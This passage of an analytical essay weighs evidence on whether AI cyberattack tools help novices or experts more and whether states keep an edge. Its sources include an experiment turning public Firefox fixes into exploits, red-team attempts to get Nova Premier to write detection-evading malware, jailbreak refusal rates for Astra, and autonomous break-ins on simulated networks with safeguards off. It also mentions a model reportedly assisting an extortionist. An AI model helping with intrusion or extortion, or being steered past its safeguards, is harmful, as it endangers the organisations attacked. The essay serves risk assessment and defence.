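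The FBI wrote that Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against many targets at once. This is close to what the four-step argument predicts, but it describes what the tool makes possible rather than who uses it. The FBI hasn't published a breakdown of users, so nobody outside the agency knows how many attackers were novices and how many were experienced hackers saving time.

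### More attacks without better attackers

The NCSC added two remarks that seem to weaken its November warning: none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and the tools that the AI agents operate gave a typical attacker no new capability. Yet it also credited the frameworks with "an uplift in capability". These statements are consistent if the uplift comes from the framework that runs the tools, rather than from the tools themselves, which are common security programs. The framework works faster than a person, tries everything, learns immediately from failure and costs little.

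Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 attackers each try five organisations a month and succeed 4% of the time, which makes 20 break-ins. They then adopt a framework that succeeds only 2% of the time but lets each of them try 100 organisations a month. Break-ins rise to 200 a month, but the attackers are no more skilled, and they still can't break into a well-defended ministry if none of them could before.

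Thoroughness can also improve an attacker's odds against a single victim. Suppose a company has 200 systems facing the internet, each with a 1% chance of containing a mistake that the attacker knows how to exploit. A person with the patience to check 20 of them has an 18% chance of finding at least one. An AI agent that knows no more but checks all 200 has an 87% chance. This helps most against large, untidy organisations, and doesn't help when the only way in is a flaw that the attacker can't recognise.

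The frameworks clearly raise the total number of successful attacks, and probably give weak attackers a large relative gain. They are much weaker evidence about operations that only highly capable states can carry out. The NCSC found them noisy, but warned that later frameworks may be quieter.

### What is a lead of months worth?

Someone who thinks states will stay ahead can accept all this and reply that the most advanced capability is still scarce. Anthropic and OpenAI require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploits. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By the time an open model can find the same flaws, defenders may have fixed many of them, and attackers will need a stronger model to find the rest. Each new frontier model can renew the lead. An attacker who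 uses that lead to get into a valuable network may also stay there long after others catch up.

This lead may not belong to states in general, though. AI companies that restrict release give access only to organisations they trust, which excludes Chinese, Russian and North Korean hackers as well as criminals. Those hackers can try to steal access, and China's government may be able to get early access to Chinese models. But a months-long gap between American closed models and open ones mainly benefits the United States and the allies and companies it shares the closed models with. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai objects to the restrictions on the grounds that small security teams and developers of open-source software also need advanced tools for defence.

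Money gives states a more general advantage. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an Epoch AI experiment with GLM-5.3 and the Firefox web browser. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive them, and the researchers gave the model that public code. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, each within 48 hours and for about $1,000 in computing. But the whole Firefox project, including preparing a realistic test environment, cost more than $100,000, and the researchers spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success.

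A state can absorb a $100,000 loss on a failed attempt far more easily than a novice can, and an organised criminal group is somewhere in between. Such a group might pay for development once and sell the result to many customers, much as ransomware sellers already do. The experiment is also some evidence that zero-days are within reach of open models, because the attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second flaw that nobody had published.

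The argument that states' private malware collections give them an advantage has held up less well. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* reports that in 2025 the NCSC still expected only highly capable states to have the resources to build their own offensive models. Z.ai has since trained a model on hacking practice and released it for free. A state's private data could still help with unusual systems that such training doesn't cover, such as power station controls. A guest commentator for RUSI expects that once everyone has similar tools for finding flaws, the advantage will shift to niche skills, operations against physical equipment, and insiders.

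The best reply to the whole case is that most victims fix flaws more slowly than open models can exploit them. A lead in finding new flaws matters only until a fix is public, and the Firefox experiment suggests that an open model may need less than two days to turn that fix into an exploit. Verizon's 2025 annual study of data breaches found that organisations had completely fixed only about 54% of the flaws it examined in devices that connect them to the internet, and the median fix took 32 days. Organisations that never fix a flaw remain exposed to criminals whether those criminals are four months behind a state or seven.

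KBY Technologies reports that in a post on 1 December the NCSC told organisations to install fixes on internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. The NCSC expected open models to reach hacking ability comparable to that of the latest frontier models during 2027. The newer of the two models in the test behind that post came out in November 2026, so if open models lag by four to six months, they would catch up with it between March and May 2027. An organisation that follows the advice will mostly be at risk from attackers who have something better than a public fix and a free model. Against such an organisation, a few months' lead helps an attacker a great deal, and a state with access to the best models is more likely to have that lead than a criminal is.

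## Do tests show that AI helps novices or experts more?

Unlike attack counts, an experiment can separate what AI contributes from what an attacker would have managed anyway. It needs four groups attempting the same realistic tasks: novices and experts, each with and without AI. Everyone should have internet access, because a novice without a chatbot can still use a search engine. The gap between the two novice groups is the novices' uplift, and the gap between the two expert groups is the experts'. Researchers have to compare the two gaps to find out who gains more.

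Having the model attempt the tasks alone also helps, since that shows how much the person adds. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which is about biology rather than hacking, compared novices with and without AI, unaided experts, and models alone. It had no group of experts using AI, so it couldn't show whether novices or experts gain more.

### Replacing skill or multiplying it

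If AI replaces skill, novices should gain most. Someone who knows little ends up about as good as the model, while an expert who was already that good gains almost nothing. If AI instead multiplies skill, experts should gain most, because they know what to ask for, notice when the model is wrong, and can finish a job it leaves half done.

| Invented figures: tasks solved out of 100 | Novice | Expert |
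|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 10 | 60 |
| With AI that replaces skill and solves 50 alone | 50 | 60 |
| With AI that multiplies skill by 1.5 | 15 | 90 |

If AI replaces the user's skill, the novice solves 40 more tasks and the expert none. If AI multiplies that skill, the novice solves 5 more and the expert 30, which is the same relative gain for both. The expert's relative gain is larger only if the multiplier rises with skill.

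The answer can change as models improve. If a later model solves 95 of these tasks alone, anyone who can start it will solve about 95, so the operator's skill will hardly matter. Skill may still matter a lot on harder tasks that the model can't finish alone.

### Trials with people

An early Meta trial, described in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), tested both novices and experts. The participants were 62 Meta employees, 31 of them experts in offensive security and 31 technical staff without that background. They tried to scout a network, identify a possible vulnerability and exploit it. They first worked with only the internet, then attempted a different challenge with help from Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither group did significantly better with the model than with internet access alone.

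With so few people, the trial could have missed a sizeable gain. If half of the 31 novices completed a phase without the model, and we treat the two stages as independent, the 95% margin of error on any change would be about 25 percentage points. For the difference between the novices' change and the experts', it would be about 35 points. Testing the same people twice probably narrows these margins somewhat, but everyone used the model second, so the trial can't separate the effect of AI from any effect of practice or tiredness.

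The novices weren't complete beginners either, since Meta accepted only people who were familiar with a Linux terminal, a text-based way of controlling a computer. Of the 85 people it scheduled, 23 didn't complete both stages.

*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Hackers do this to look for flaws, and defenders do it to understand malware. With AI, the novices' rate of understanding roughly doubled and matched the experts', while the experts gained little. The 24 novices and 24 experts worked on two challenges in the style of a hacking competition, with GPT-4o as the default model, according to the review *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering* (2025).

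This is the best evidence here from human participants that AI replaces skill. But it covers only one part of an attack, and the experts may have gained little partly because they could already handle the challenges. The model's invented answers also misled some participants, and an expert is presumably more likely to catch such errors.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one novice through a series of capture-the-flag tasks, in which competitors break into deliberately flawed systems to find a hidden piece of text. The novice, one of the paper's two authors, was a computer science student who had about six years' experience running computer systems but no hacking experience. She used an agentic framework, mostly with Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, on five tasks from Austria's national competition. The averages below are based on self-reported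 results from people who had tried the same tasks.

| Task and official difficulty | Novice with AI: hours | Competitors' average: hours | Novice with AI: attempts | Competitors' average: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 7 | 1.8 | 19 | 4.4 |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 1 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Nokia (easy) | 1 | 2.3 | 5 | 2.7 |
| KDF_Dream (medium), not solved | 10 | 3.3 | 20 | 2.3 |
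| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 4 | 7.7 | 10 | 5.0 |

The student solved four of the five tasks, including the hard one, which only two of the four competitors who reported on it had solved. She made more attempts than average at every task but spent less time on each. AI seems to have let her try many approaches quickly but not to have been much good at picking the right one.

The study had no control condition, so we can't tell how many tasks the student would have solved without AI. The 29 competitors who answered the survey can't serve as a control group, because only about a fifth called themselves beginners and most had some experience of using AI in their work. The framework also couldn't use a debugging tool properly on the beginner task, so the student had to do part of the analysis by hand. The student's six years of technical work probably helped with that, and a novice without that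 experience might have got stuck.

Amazon tested its Nova Premier model with experts. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) describe how the company's own security teams tried to get the model to produce malware that avoids detection and to find zero-days in open-source software. The teams concluded that the model's safeguards withstood the attempts and that it stayed below Amazon's threshold for critical risk.

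The evaluation included no novices and no experts working without the model, and Amazon reported neither the number of testers nor how much the model helped them. It is therefore better evidence of whether experts could get past the safeguards than of what they would gain by doing so. In a separate automated test on 40 capture-the-flag tasks, Nova Premier did no better overall than its predecessor, although it had more knowledge of security. Krishna and colleagues found that it often described a correct plan and then failed to carry it out. A skilled operator could have carried out such a plan, but a novice probably could not have.

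Only the Meta and Basque trials compared both skill levels with and without AI, and they used models from 2024. The other two studies mostly used models from 2024 and early 2025. Since then, models have become much better at finishing the work themselves, which is the change most likely to favour replacement.

### Models working alone

In 2024 Meta also tested Llama 3 as an autonomous agent in a simulated ransomware attack. The model was moderately good at identifying vulnerabilities but struggled to choose and apply a way of exploiting them, so an attacker would have needed that skill.

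By April 2026, models could do much more. The AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that it finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The institute had planted a route in the network for models to find.

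Its newer range, Zero Energy, is the network behind the NCSC's post of 1 December. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has no planted attack route, and the institute had experts review the design for security weaknesses. AISI reports that the older model that never succeeded there was GPT-5.6 Sol. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives figures for the two newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of about $168 per success. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median of $429, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth.

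Twelve successes in twelve attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. But the difference between 74% and 100% matters little to an attacker who can try again for a few hundred dollars. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July 2026, so the change from no successes to success on every attempt took a few months, although the institute notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

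Both Astra models got in by generating ideas about possible weaknesses, testing them and building their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. A novice would previously have needed an expert for this kind of work.

### What Zero Energy leaves out

The AI Security Institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work, according to the abstract of its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A novice using the public version would have to get past them. OpenAI reports in *path to astra* that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who keeps trying may still get through, but OpenAI also monitors accounts and places tighter limits on those it considers risky. Getting around these protections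 also takes some skill, at least until an open-weight model catches up.

A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords but effectively started with a foothold, so the result is much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. The institute plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version. This limit may matter less than it seems for criminals, since they can buy a foothold from an access broker.

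The network had automated security controls but no security team responding, so the test can't show whether the models would have stayed undetected or kept their access once noticed. The network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left the models fewer ways in but also less to search through. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC warned against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The agency did think it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, and expected defenders could probably detect such attacks.

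Some press coverage compared the fastest run, which took a little over five hours, with the five months that people spent building the range. Building a range is a different task from hacking it, so the comparison doesn't show how long a human expert would have needed, or whether a novice without AI could have made any progress.

### Does the operator's skill still matter?

A novice with the same setup could probably have matched an expert's success rate on Zero Energy, because an expert could hardly have improved on the model's own rate. The replacement hypothesis predicts this. But a test on which the model always succeeds can't show what an expert might add on a harder one.

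*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes a harder test using real, current software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30% of the medium ones, up from 15%. It solved none of the hardest. An expert might turn some of the failures into successes by spotting a promising lead or a mistake, while a novice might not recognise them as failures. This is a guess, because Irregular tested the model without human help. If it is right, AI could replace skill against ordinary targets but make skilled hackers more effective against the best-defended ones.

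Zero Energy weakens the argument that advanced attacks will remain limited to states because expertise is scarce. At the median price, about 60 successful runs of GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $10,000, far less than employing a team of skilled hackers. But that price covers only the computing. The institute's specialists prepared the environment, gave the model a goal and ran it with its safeguards off.

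They had also chosen the target, as people still did in the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. A novice may not know which company has something worth stealing, or which small supplier offers a way into a larger one. A novice who can't tell whether the model is attracting attention also won't know when to slow it down or stop it.

Profiting from the access takes more work. Someone who steals research files has to find a buyer or pressure the victim into paying, then collect the money without being traced. AI may help with this too, as Claude helped the extortionist in Anthropic's 2025 report, but the Zero Energy test ended before this stage. An intelligence agency has less of this work to do, since it usually wants the files for itself.
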